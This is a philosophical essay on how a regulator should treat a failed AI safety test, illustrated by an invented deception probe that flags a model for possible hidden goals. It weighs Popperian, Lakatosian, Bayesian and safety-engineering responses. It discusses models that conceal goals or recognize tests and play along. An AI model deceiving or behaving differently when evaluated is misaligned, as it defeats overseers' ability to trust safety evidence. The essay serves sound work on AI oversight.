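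Lakatos allowed scientists to keep revising a theory as long as the resulting series of theories is progressive. A change is theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts things that the old one did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. He wanted theoretical progress at every step and empirical progress at least now and then. Otherwise, the program is degenerating. He rejected as unscientific any change that removes a contradiction only by reinterpreting words.

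Lakatos used to tell his students a story about a planet that strays from its predicted path. An astronomer who trusts Newton's theory blames a small unseen planet, calculates its orbit and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope shows nothing, the astronomer blames a cloud of cosmic dust for hiding the planet and sends up a satellite to find it. If the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer might blame its instruments. Each hypothesis satisfies Popper's rule because it predicts something new, but the astronomer never questions Newton's theory. If none of these things is ever found, the series makes no empirical progress, even though each hypothesis was testable. A developer could likewise blame a failed test on the probe, then the prompts, then the software, with a testable hypothesis each time, and a regulator who looked only at the latest hypothesis would see nothing wrong.

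Lakatos also considered how to choose between a theory and the instrument that seems to refute it. If readings from a radio telescope contradict a theory of gravity, he advised trying to replace first the theory of gravity, then the theory of the telescope, then possibly both, and keeping whichever combination leads to the most new predictions that come true. The developer would therefore have to work out what else should be true if the probe is faulty, and then what else should be true if the model does have hidden goals. The developer's four replies all omit the second step.

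### Objections and replies

Popper admitted that his rules were conventions, and compared them to the rules of chess. He also admitted that argument alone couldn't settle his dispute with the conventionalists, because the two sides want different things from science. Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, argues that Popper gave no reason to think that following these rules gives us a better chance of achieving the aims of science.

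This matters less in regulation, where the aim is fairly clear. The regulator wants to find out whether a model is dangerous before people use it. If the developer may revise the safety case to fit any result, the case will look the same whether or not the model is dangerous, and the regulator learns nothing from it. It also does no harm that the rules are conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper compared scientists who accept an observation to a jury, which reaches a verdict by following agreed rules, though a court can quash it later. Maxwell's complaint still has some force, because a revision may make bold predictions and be false, as the one that proposed Vulcan was. A revision that predicts nothing new may also be true, since perhaps somebody really did mix up two files. Popper's rules help a regulator see which revisions it can check, but the regulator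 must still find out whether those revisions are true.

Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, makes the more basic objection that the idea of "avoiding a refutation" is incoherent. He defends the ordinary sense of "refute," which is to prove a claim false. The strange orbit of Uranus did not prove Newton's law of gravitation false, so Adams and Le Verrier had no refutation to avoid. If someone had proved the law false, no hypothesis about another planet could have saved it. Bamford thinks that Popper wrongly inferred from a failed prediction that the theory stands refuted unless someone saves it. He thinks Lakatos inherited the mistake as a "siege mentality," as if major theories were always under attack and needed dogmatic defenders.

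In Bamford's account, the astronomers were being reasonable. They knew very little about the region beyond Uranus. Their assumption that it contained no planet was convenient, but they had hardly any reason to believe it, so it was the natural one to suspect.

Bamford seems to be right that the word "avoid" assumes a verdict has already gone against the theory, but the rules don't need that word. They can require anyone who wants to keep relying on a claim after a failed prediction to say which premise was false, what should replace it, and what the replacement predicts. Bamford's account also raises the question of how good the reasons for an assumption were before the test, which Popper's rules leave out. A developer that had checked its probe on thousands of transcripts has less excuse for blaming it than one that had merely hoped it would work. But the second developer is still in an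 uncomfortable position, because it had been asking a regulator to rely on a convenient assumption, whereas astronomers could adopt one at no risk to anyone.

Lakatos himself raised the objection that matters most for regulators. He held that scientists recognize an experiment as decisive only in hindsight, often decades later. Newton claimed Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses as crucial evidence for his own theory and against Descartes's, but scientists accepted it as such only about 100 years later.

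Lakatos's best example concerns a faulty procedure. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's supporters said the samples were impure and spent decades inventing better ways to purify them. In 1860 Jean Stas, who had made some of the most careful measurements, decided that the idea had no foundation. Ernest Rutherford's school found the hidden mistake in the 20th century. Chemists had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements, but ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions. Prout's supporters had been right to blame the purification, but it took about a century to show this.

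Lakatos set no time limit for a research program to succeed. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, recalls the taunt of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend: if scientists may wait for success, "why not wait a bit longer?" A regulator that must decide by a release date can't use a rule with no time limit.

Lakatos was asking when scientists should give up a line of research, whereas a regulator decides whether people may use a particular model now. Lakatos later wrote that scientists may reasonably stick to a degenerating program if they admit its poor record, but that journals should reject their papers and foundations should refuse to fund them. Similarly, a developer could keep believing its core claim and improving its probe without being allowed to release the model. Lakatos also held that scientists shouldn't eliminate a theory until they have a better one. That doesn't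 apply to safety cases, because a regulator can reject one without having its own theory about the model.

A regulator can also judge the record up to the day of the decision by checking whether each revision has predicted something new and whether any of those predictions have come true. A developer with one untested revision is in the same position as Le Verrier with Vulcan in 1859. The revision may turn out to be right, but none of its predictions have been confirmed yet.

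Sometimes nobody can run the test. Branahl proposes a third category, the stagnant program, for research that outside obstacles have cut off from new evidence, as has happened in parts of fundamental physics. Branahl considers such a program neither promising nor discouraging, and thinks scientists should be patient with it. A developer might fairly say the same of a revision that can't be tested without interpretability tools that don't exist yet. But for a regulator, patience would mean withholding approval of the model in the meantime.

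Finally, the two sides can agree beforehand on what result would support a revision and the date by which it must appear. Any date is arbitrary and will sometimes be unfair. Prout's supporters, for example, would have missed any deadline shorter than a hundred years. But a developer that is right would only be delayed, since it can come back when it has the result.

### Scoring the four replies

Raising the limit to 50 flags breaks Popper's rule. Running the probe on 1,000 transcripts can produce anywhere from 0 to 1,000 flags. The original case ruled out the 995 results above 5, and the new one rules out only the 950 results above 50. Grünbaum's difficulty about comparing theories doesn't arise, because the new case rules out nothing that the old one allowed. The officials who decided that O-rings could erode a little made the same kind of change.

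A separate run on honest transcripts would make the reply acceptable only if the developer then committed to the false-alarm rate it measured. If that rate is 45 in 1,000, another 1,000 honest transcripts should produce between 32 and 58 false alarms about 19 times out of 20. A count of 10 or 100 would be evidence against that rate, whereas a limit of "at most 50" is compatible with a count of 10.

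Popper would let the developer redefine "hidden goal" as long as it did so openly, treated the result as a new safety case, and checked that any old evidence still applied before reusing it. If a goal now counts only when it persists from one conversation to the next, the core claim rules out less than before, and Lakatos rejected this kind of verbal change unless it came with a new prediction. The closest precedent is the turbine blades, where engine officials needed evidence that cracks grow slowly. Here the developer needs evidence that the model's goals don't last. It could predict that if the model works on one project across 20 separate conversations, with its notes carried over, no aim it conceals in one conversation will reappear in another. That prediction could easily fail. Even if it succeeds, the developer still has to show that a goal lasting for a single conversation can't do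 serious harm, which may be difficult if some conversations go on for days.

The reply that the probe reacts to conversation about deception can satisfy Worrall's condition, because it has consequences for transcripts that nobody has collected. The developer could gather 200 honest transcripts about fraud. The probe should flag about one of them under the original assumptions and many under the new one. The developer could also instruct the model to lie about some harmless subject, such as train times, in 200 conversations that never mention lying. The new assumption implies that the probe will flag few of these.

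If both predictions came true, the developer would have learned something about its probe, and Lakatos would call the change progressive. But the developer would also have shown that the probe can't detect deception, which would leave the safety case without a test of its core claim. Popper's rule applies to the system as a whole, so the developer would have to add another detector and state a limit for it before running it.

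The remaining reply, that the model recognized the test and played along, puts more at risk if the developer states it precisely. It implies that if the model does the same 1,000 tasks with every sign of a test removed, the probe will flag no more than 5 transcripts. If the probe flags about 40 again, the reply has failed and the core claim is less credible than before. But the developer needs a way to tell, without relying on the flags, whether the model has recognized a test. Otherwise it can answer any bad result by saying that the model must have noticed, much as Velikovsky attributed missing records to amnesia.

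## The Bayesian view: blame is shared out by probability

Bayesians start with how believable each assumption was before the test, which Popper's rules leave out. They measure belief on a scale from 0 to 1 and update it with Bayes' theorem. On this view, a failed test changes the probability of the core claim and of every auxiliary assumption, so nobody has to pick a single one to blame. Anyone willing to put numbers on a few judgments can calculate the size of each change.

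Bayesians can accept the holists' point about logic. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) separates the logical form of the problem, in which people know only that some statement in the group is false, from an epistemic form, in which they also have reasons to suspect one statement more than another. Bayesians can express those reasons as probabilities.

Let E be the test result. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the core claim H before the test, and P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting E if H is true. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior, the probability of H after the test:

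P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Auxiliary assumptions come in through the likelihood. With a single assumption A, whose truth is independent of H:

P(E | H) = P(E | H and A) × P(A) + P(E | H and not A) × P(not A)

When H and A together make the result very unlikely, H can remain credible only if the last term is large. That term is large if A was already doubtful before the test and the result would be unsurprising if A were false.

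### Newton and the moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling first applied Bayesian reasoning to Duhem's problem in 1979, using an episode from astronomy. The moon seemed to have sped up slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and astronomers took it as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

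This looks like dogmatism, but Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that it was rational. A typical astronomer might have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6. Hardly any rival theory would have led people to expect the speeding-up either. Dorling put the share that would, weighted by plausibility, at one in 50. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 0.9 becomes 9. If H and A together rule out the result, and it would be unsurprising if A were false, then:

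new odds on H = old odds on H / (1 + r × odds on A)

Here r is 1/50, and the odds on A, the assumption about tides, are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds on Newton's theory fall from 9 to about 8.7, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897. The probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling then tried other priors. When the assumption starts at 0.99, higher than the theory, its probability still falls further, to 0.165, while the theory's falls to 0.75. So the least probable statement does not always lose the most probability. It matters more whether the theory's rivals predicted the result. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism, but they grew richer. Most rival theories had implied this, so the probability of Marx's theory falls sharply whatever its defenders say about the auxiliary assumptions. Popper also condemned the Marxists' excuses, but his reason was that they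 predicted nothing new.

Howson and Urbach (2005), in *Scientific reasoning*, treat Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights in the same way. Their chemist starts by assigning a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis and 0.6 to the assumptions behind the measurements. After a conflicting result for chlorine, the probability of the hypothesis falls to about 0.88 and that of the assumptions to 0.07. Given these numbers, Prout's supporters could reasonably keep blaming their samples.

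### The 40 flags in numbers

An alarm is any result as far above the limit of 5 flags as the developer's 40. H is the claim that the model has no hidden goals. A is the assumption that the probe is valid, which combines A1 and A3. Before the test, H has a probability of 0.9 and A has a probability of 0.7, and the two are independent. These numbers are invented, like the example.

If the model has no hidden goals and the probe is valid, the chance of an alarm is 0.02. Almost all of that comes from mishaps other than ordinary false alarms, such as the model recognizing the test and playing along. If the model has hidden goals and the probe is valid, the chance is 0.9. An invalid probe raises an alarm with probability 0.3, whatever the model's goals.

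| Hidden goals? | Probe valid? | Probability before | Chance of an alarm | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| No | No | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Yes | No | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the total chance of an alarm, about 0.17. Adding up the rows where each assumption holds gives the new probabilities: H falls from 0.9 to 0.57 and A from 0.7 to 0.46. The most likely explanation is still that the model is innocent and the probe faulty, but the developer would be rash to rely on that explanation.

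The moon's behavior counted much less against Newton's theory than a triggered probe counts against a developer's core claim. Few of the theory's rivals predicted the moon's behavior, whereas a valid probe should react to a model with hidden goals. Such a model is three times as likely to set off a valid probe as any model is to set off an invalid one. The corresponding ratio for Newton's rivals was one-fiftieth. A developer therefore can't cite the moon as a precedent for keeping almost all its confidence in its core claim.

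A separate check on the probe would return the probability of H to 0.90 if it showed that the probe is invalid, or lower it to 0.17 if it showed that the probe is valid. The developer's claim that the probe is faulty is therefore worth investigating, but until somebody investigates it, the developer can't claim a probability for H above 0.57.

Had the probe raised no alarm, H would have risen to 0.97. The two possible outcomes are tied together, because the prior has to equal the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome was:

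0.17 × 0.57 + 0.83 × 0.97 ≈ 0.9

If a clean result would raise the probability of H, an alarm must lower it. So a developer who plans to cite a clean result as support can't plan to treat an alarm as irrelevant. This requirement is weaker than Popper's demand that some result should count as a refutation, but it rules out a safety case that testing can only make more probable.

### What it costs to blame the probe

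Suppose a regulator requires H to have a probability of at least 0.95, and approves a model after a clean probe result raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.97. Later the same probe raises an alarm, and the developer proves beyond doubt that the probe was never valid. The probability of H then returns to 0.90, below the regulator's threshold, because an invalid probe was just as likely to give a clean result for a deceiving model as for an honest one. This holds however many clean results the probe had given. By showing that the alarm is not evidence of hidden goals, the developer has also lost the evidence that got the model approved. Safety engineers would call the proof an undercutting defeater, because it removes support for the claim without showing that the claim is false.

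H returns to exactly 0.90 only because the example treats an invalid probe as completely uninformative. If the probe worked somewhat, the developer might keep part of its earlier support, but the alarm would also still be evidence. The developer can't count the clean results in full and dismiss the alarm unless the fault arose after the clean results or affected only the transcripts in the later run, and either claim would need its own evidence.

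Doubts about the probe before the test have a similar effect:

| Confidence that the probe is valid | H after an alarm | H after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

If the developer has little confidence in a probe, an alarm from it lowers the probability of the core claim, H, by only a limited amount. But even a clean result from that probe leaves the probability of H at 0.94, just short of what the regulator requires. If the regulator had required only 0.90, the developer could have met the requirement without running the probe, and would have had a reason to choose a poor one. Because the requirement is above the prior, the developer needs a more reliable probe, and an alarm from that probe would lower the probability of H much further.

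### What makes an assumption ad hoc

A developer who replaces an assumption after a failed test usually makes the result look less surprising. But Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, points out that a claim h and an added assumption a are almost always less probable together than h is alone, just as two coins are less likely to both land heads than one coin is to land heads. This holds even when the evidence is much more probable given h and a together than given h alone. In one of Wilcox's examples, a man who believes that the Earth is 12,000 years old says that God buried dinosaur fossils to test people's faith. That would explain the fossils perfectly, but someone who hadn't heard of them would have had little reason to expect God to do it.

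Bayesians use "ad hoc" in different senses. Some apply it to any assumption introduced to save a claim, including a good one, while Wilcox keeps it for attempts that fail. When the term is used as a criticism, it means that the assumption has a low probability before the test and no support from elsewhere. *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) adds that the claim itself becomes less probable when it needs an improbable assumption and its denial does not. The paper distinguishes this loss of probability from bad reasoning about it. A developer may propose an unlikely fault in the probe without reasoning badly, as long as it admits how unlikely the fault is.

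James Hawthorne gives a formula for the cost in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses*. Under some mild assumptions about independence, replacing an old auxiliary with a new one changes the standing of a claim by roughly this factor:

(likelihood with new auxiliary / likelihood with old auxiliary) × (support for new auxiliary / support for old auxiliary)

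Suppose the new auxiliary is that the probe reacts to talk about deception, which makes an alarm 45 times as probable for an innocent model (0.9 instead of 0.02). If the developer's earlier, thorough tests favored the probe's validity by 100 to 1, the factor is 45/100, and the developer would do better to keep the old assumption and treat the alarm as an unexplained false alarm. If the evidence favored validity by only 2 to 1, the factor is 22.5 and the new auxiliary is a real improvement. The same revision can therefore be ad hoc for one developer and reasonable for another, depending on how well each had tested its probe. But it is reasonable for the second developer only because it had little evidence that its probe was valid, which also means that the probe's clean results were only weak evidence of the model's innocence.

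The developer's proposal to redefine "hidden goal" affects the prior instead. A claim that rules out less is at least as probable as the original, so the developer can raise the probability of H above 0.95 by weakening H, without any new evidence. A regulator who checks only the probability would miss that the claim had been weakened.

### Who chooses the probabilities?

A developer can also protect its claim by choosing a convenient prior. In the example, the probability of H is still 0.95 after an alarm if the developer set it at about 0.993 beforehand. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" in which one takes the verdict that scientists reached and finds probabilities that justify it. Swapping the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary would give the opposite verdict by the same theorem. Mayo concludes that Bayesians have restated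 Duhem's problem as the problem of justifying the numbers. Some Bayesians are uneasy about Dorling's example too. Hartmann (2024), who considers Bayesianism a progressive research program, doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution.

Dorling replies that a conclusion deserves trust only if it holds under reasonable changes to the numbers, and his conclusion about the moon does. A regulator can apply the same check. No starting probability for H between 0.5 and 0.99 leaves it at 0.95 after an alarm, so a developer who reported 0.95 would have to claim near-certainty before the test. The regulator could fairly ask where that near-certainty came from and why the developer ran the test at all. Writing down the priors beforehand also stops the developer from claiming after an alarm that it never trusted the probe.

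The probability of an alarm if H is false is harder to defend, because "the model has hidden goals" covers many possibilities, including some that nobody has thought of. Mayo quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who said that to estimate such a likelihood "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science." The 0.9 in the example assumes that nearly all deceptive models would set off a valid probe. If some could evade it, the right figure might be 0.5. An alarm would then leave H at 0.68, and a clean result would raise it only to 0.94. The regulator's decision could therefore depend on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

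Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), tried to do without most of these likelihoods. He thought that the standard Bayesian solution begged the question against people who say that Duhem's problem has none. He therefore isolated the blame that comes purely from learning that H and A can't both be true:

new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) / (1 − P(A | H) × P(H))

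Dividing the blame requires only the probabilities of the safety claim H and the assumption A. The more probable A was before the test, the more an alarm lowers the probability of H. If H starts at 0.9 and A at 0.7, and an alarm is treated as impossible when both are true, then an alarm lowers H to 0.73 and A to 0.19.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem. In the probe example, his formula rules out one combination and leaves the relative probabilities of the other three unchanged. But an alarm is three times as likely when the model is deceiving and the probe is valid as when the probe is invalid. The full calculation, which includes this difference, gives H a probability of only 0.57. Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim. He meant the formula to capture one part of a result's effect, and other parts could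 be added. That may answer their philosophical objection, but a regulator needs to know the whole effect, and in this example the part the formula leaves out counts against the developer.

### Severe tests

Mayo (1997) argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that belief in the core claim should not help decide whether an instrument was faulty. On her account, a hypothesis has good evidence only if it has passed a severe test, one that it would very probably have failed if it were false. Probability describes the test's reliability, and nobody has to assign a probability to the hypothesis.

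Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor who can't take the patient apart. Mayo replies that doctors don't need to, because they can test for strep throat without first working out the probability of every other illness that might cause the symptoms. Likewise, a developer can test whether its probe is valid without having an opinion about the model's goals.

Mayo's main example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice the bending that Newton's did, and the main results favored Einstein. Newton's defenders proposed other causes, including that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics showed that this would have required a large drop in temperature, which nobody had observed. The physicist Oliver Lodge was deeply committed to the ether, through which he believed he could communicate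 with his dead son. With priors like Lodge's, Bayes's theorem might have made it almost certain that something other than Einstein's gravity had bent the light, but nobody in the debate treated his conviction as evidence.

Einstein's supporters also had an awkward result to explain, a set of photographs from Sobral in Brazil that agreed with Newton's prediction. Arthur Eddington blamed a mirror that the sun's heat had distorted. His explanation was more than an attempt to rescue Einstein's theory, because the observers had recorded a serious change of focus when they developed the plates, and a standard statistical method showed that such plates couldn't give a reliable measurement. Newton's defenders had a strong motive to attack the explanation but couldn't find a flaw in it.

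Mayo also distinguishes between having positive grounds to blame an assumption and being unable to clear it. Dorling calculated that the tides almost certainly mattered, based on one anomaly and a high prior probability for Newton's theory. Mayo argues that the anomaly justified at most the weaker conclusion that astronomers couldn't yet blame Newton's theory, and that blaming an auxiliary requires showing that it was at fault.

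How a developer finds the fault also matters. Suppose it checks its probe for 20 possible faults, and each check has a 5% chance of finding a fault that isn't there. If the checks are independent, the developer has a 64% chance of finding at least one fault in a probe that has none. The fault it reports may fit the 40 flags well without having passed a severe test. The run on 200 honest transcripts about fraud would be a severe test. A valid probe would almost never flag 30 of them, so if this probe did, the developer would have good evidence that it reacts to the subject, whatever anyone thinks of the model.

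Bayesians can accept much of this. Their own calculation shows the value of a separate check, which moves the probability of H from 0.57 to either 0.90 or 0.17. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that Popperians can rate each auxiliary by how well it has stood up to tests, and that they handle Duhem's problem as well as Bayesians do. But severe tests are not always available, and in the meantime Mayo's method gives no probability for the core claim, which a regulator may want when comparing the risk of release with the drawbacks of delay.

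The two views lead to different decisions when a developer has strong evidence for its core claim from other sources. A Bayesian regulator who accepts a prior of 0.993 for that claim would still give it a probability of 0.95 after the alarm, and would let the model stay in use before anyone had checked the probe. Mayo would require the developer to test the probe before declaring it faulty, however strong the other evidence was.

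## The safety engineers' view: an unsupported assumption is enough to stop

Safety engineers would refuse to release the model after 40 flags, even if they didn't know whether the model has hidden goals or the probe is faulty. The holists, Popper and the Bayesians discuss what people should believe after a failed test, while safety engineers ask whether the developer has shown that the system is safe enough for its stated use. A developer can fail to show this even when it is true.

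### The burden of proof

Scientists may work on a theory without proving it first, but in British nuclear regulation the operator has the burden of proof. If AI developers carry the same burden, Duhem's problem matters much less. A failed test shows that the core claim or an assumption is false. If the core claim is false, the model has hidden goals and people shouldn't use it. If an assumption is false, the argument against hidden goals has a false premise. The regulator would refuse approval in either case, so it doesn't need to know which one is false. The failed test has refuted the safety case as written, though not the core claim.

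A developer with plenty of other evidence could remove the probe from the case and submit the rest. But the remaining evidence would have to support the core claim alone, and the regulator would still want an explanation of the 40 flags.

It seems fair to put the burden on developers, because they profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. They can also run the missing tests more cheaply than anyone else. The weight of the burden depends on who decides what counts as safe enough, and a developer that sets its own standard of proof may set a low one. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They argue that AI companies have also taken over the decision about how much risk is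 acceptable, and have redefined terms such as "safety case" in ways that undermine the methods behind them.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of reasons for giving up a belief. Suppose someone sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. If the painter says the wall is white, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. If the painter says only that a red lamp is shining on the wall, that is an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

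The 40 flags rebut the core claim only if the probe works. A developer who says the probe doesn't work replaces a rebutting defeater with an undercutting one. That would be a good defense if someone else had to prove the model dangerous, but it is a poor one when the developer has to prove the model safe.

Engineers have built a method around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. Safety cases are a type of assurance case. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a traditional assurance case makes a positive argument for its claim. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) starts from the doubts instead. The developer lists every reason it can find why the claim might be false, the evidence might be wrong, or the conclusion might not follow from the evidence, and then tries to eliminate them.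 *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt."

This has something in common with Popper's approach, since a claim is judged by whether it survives attempts to refute it. It also has the weakness Duhem found in crucial experiments, because nobody can be sure the list of doubts is complete.

BlackBerry QNX, a software company, prepared conventional assurance cases for its operating system in six of the years from 2010 to 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. It still switched to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company thinks the method makes a case "more honest," but says it may not suit someone trying to "push an inadequate product through certification." The company is describing its own product, but it had no obvious need to change a method that the auditors kept accepting.

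### No credible doubt left

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, require the developer to keep looking for defeaters until the case is indefeasible. This means that the developer has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, borrows this criterion from the philosophy of knowledge. He argues that knowing for certain that a system is safe would take omniscience, so people have to settle for well-justified belief.

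A developer can show that a supposed defeater is not one, or change the system or the case so that it no longer applies. The developer can also examine the defeater, consciously decide to accept it, and record it as a residual doubt. The criterion does not allow a developer to leave a known doubt unaddressed.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is very close to the probe. Software testers rely on an "oracle," which is whatever they use to judge whether each test came out correctly. Suppose the developer validated its oracle extensively on the previous version of the system. That sounds like strong evidence, but the requirements have since changed a little, and the old validation gives no information about the changed ones. To weigh a piece of evidence e for a claim c, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false:

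[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Strong evidence gives a value well above 0, and evidence against the claim gives a negative value. In the example the value is 0, even though nobody has found a fault in the oracle, so the validation adds nothing until someone learns more about the oracle and the new requirements. The same would be true of a deception probe that researchers had tested only on last year's model.

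The safety engineers also want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the premises guarantee the conclusion. Any gap then shows up as a missing premise. They suggest marking incomplete steps early in development with the premise "something missing here," which has no evidence to support it.

This standard is hard to meet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a case that an AI model couldn't help with cyberattacks. The part had only seven components, but reaching 95% confidence in its conclusion took 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. By the same arithmetic, a developer whose argument depended on the three assumptions about the probe and the test would need about 98.3% confidence in each. In the Bayesian example, the developer had only 70%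 confidence in the two assumptions about the probe together.

The arithmetic assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. If a developer has several separate lines of evidence for the same claim, each might not need to be as strong, which is a good reason not to rest a core claim on one probe.

### Cases that fit together too well

The writers of a safety case may answer every defeater on their list and still produce a bad case, because they have made everything fit. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call this "pathological coherence." They point out that organizational myths and over-polished safety cases can be highly coherent, and that people sometimes achieve coherence by leaving things out. Their paper, from August 2026, suggests that reviewers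 ask:

- whether the writers excluded awkward facts;
- whether they admitted doubts in one place but neutralized them in the case as a whole;
- whether they took alternative explanations seriously;
- whether the case became coherent only when they narrowed the boundary of the system;
- whether they represented dissenting experts or smoothed their views away;
- whether the case resists or absorbs anomalies too easily.

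They tried out their wider method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They started from a safety case published by Google DeepMind, which one of them had helped review as an outsider. They found that the method's questions led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. Because they tested their own method on an imaginary company, the trial shows that people can use it, but not yet that it catches bad safety cases.

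The last question on the list is the central worry in this subject, but its phrase "too easily" is vague. Popper's rule could make it more exact if a reviewer asked the developer to name a result that would contradict the revised case, and to say what the developer would do if that result appeared.

Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to record any unease about a case. Unease that an investigation doesn't resolve becomes a defeater. Duhem's "good sense" then has the more modest role of helping a regulator decide what to investigate.

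### When a number crosses its limit

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, relies less on reviewers' feelings. It requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, an indicator might track how often one sensor misses pedestrians.

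People who work with the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard take a breached safety performance indicator to refute the claim it is attached to. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, write that when an indicator is breached, "the associated claim has been falsified." They offered this definition as a more precise version of the one in the standard, to which Koopman was a principal contributor. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, attribute the same definition to the standard itself and interpret it the same way. They add that a claim can be false even when all its indicators stay within their limits.

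The refuted claim is often a minor one. Ratiu and colleagues explain that safety mechanisms and margins can keep a failure in one part of a vehicle from causing an accident, so the top claim may still hold. Some breaches can also be detected only across a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometers. A single incident may therefore be within budget. Even if the true rate were exactly on budget, two or more incidents would occur in the first 100 million kilometers about a quarter of the time.

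A broken sensor or a logging error could also push a number over its limit, as Duhem could point out. But a developer who accepts the standard has agreed in advance how to treat a breach, much as Popper wanted scientists to do. The developer should look for the root cause and then respond, which might mean rewriting the safety case, changing the software, reducing the vehicles' speed or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

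Developers still have a lot of discretion. They may update the indicators as the system changes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever creates the safety case also has to define what "safe" means. The standard requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says the assessor can work for the same company.

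Developers choose which claim each indicator belongs to. If the probe's limit of 5 flags belongs to the claim that the model has no hidden goals, 40 flags refute that claim. If the limit belongs to the claim that the probe works as expected on this model, 40 flags refute only that claim. A regulator should have the developer put this choice in writing before the test.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. One would record any serious loss that happened while the others stayed within their limits. For the probe, the equivalent would be a count of the lies it missed but people caught in some other way.

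### Who looks for the doubts?

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has made the best-known argument against safety cases, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and elsewhere. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, she argued that confirmation bias had led to incorrect conclusions in most of the published safety cases she had seen. People who set out to show that a system is safe notice the evidence for safety and overlook the rest, and reviewers have the same bias. Regulators would also need an impractical level of expertise to judge each company's argument individually. Leveson preferred detailed rules based on past experience.

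If Leveson is right, giving the developer the burden of proof achieves little, because the developer will think it has met the burden and the regulator will tend to agree. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a related problem, in which safety work makes people more confident without telling them anything new about whether the system is safe. The Nimrod safety case had this effect, as would a probe that never flagged anything.

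A participant in the same mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, thought "confirmation bias" was the wrong name for what Leveson had described, but conceded that people might wrongly judge a system safe more often when they write safety cases than when they tick off specific measures. Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement." The comparison alone is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any rules.

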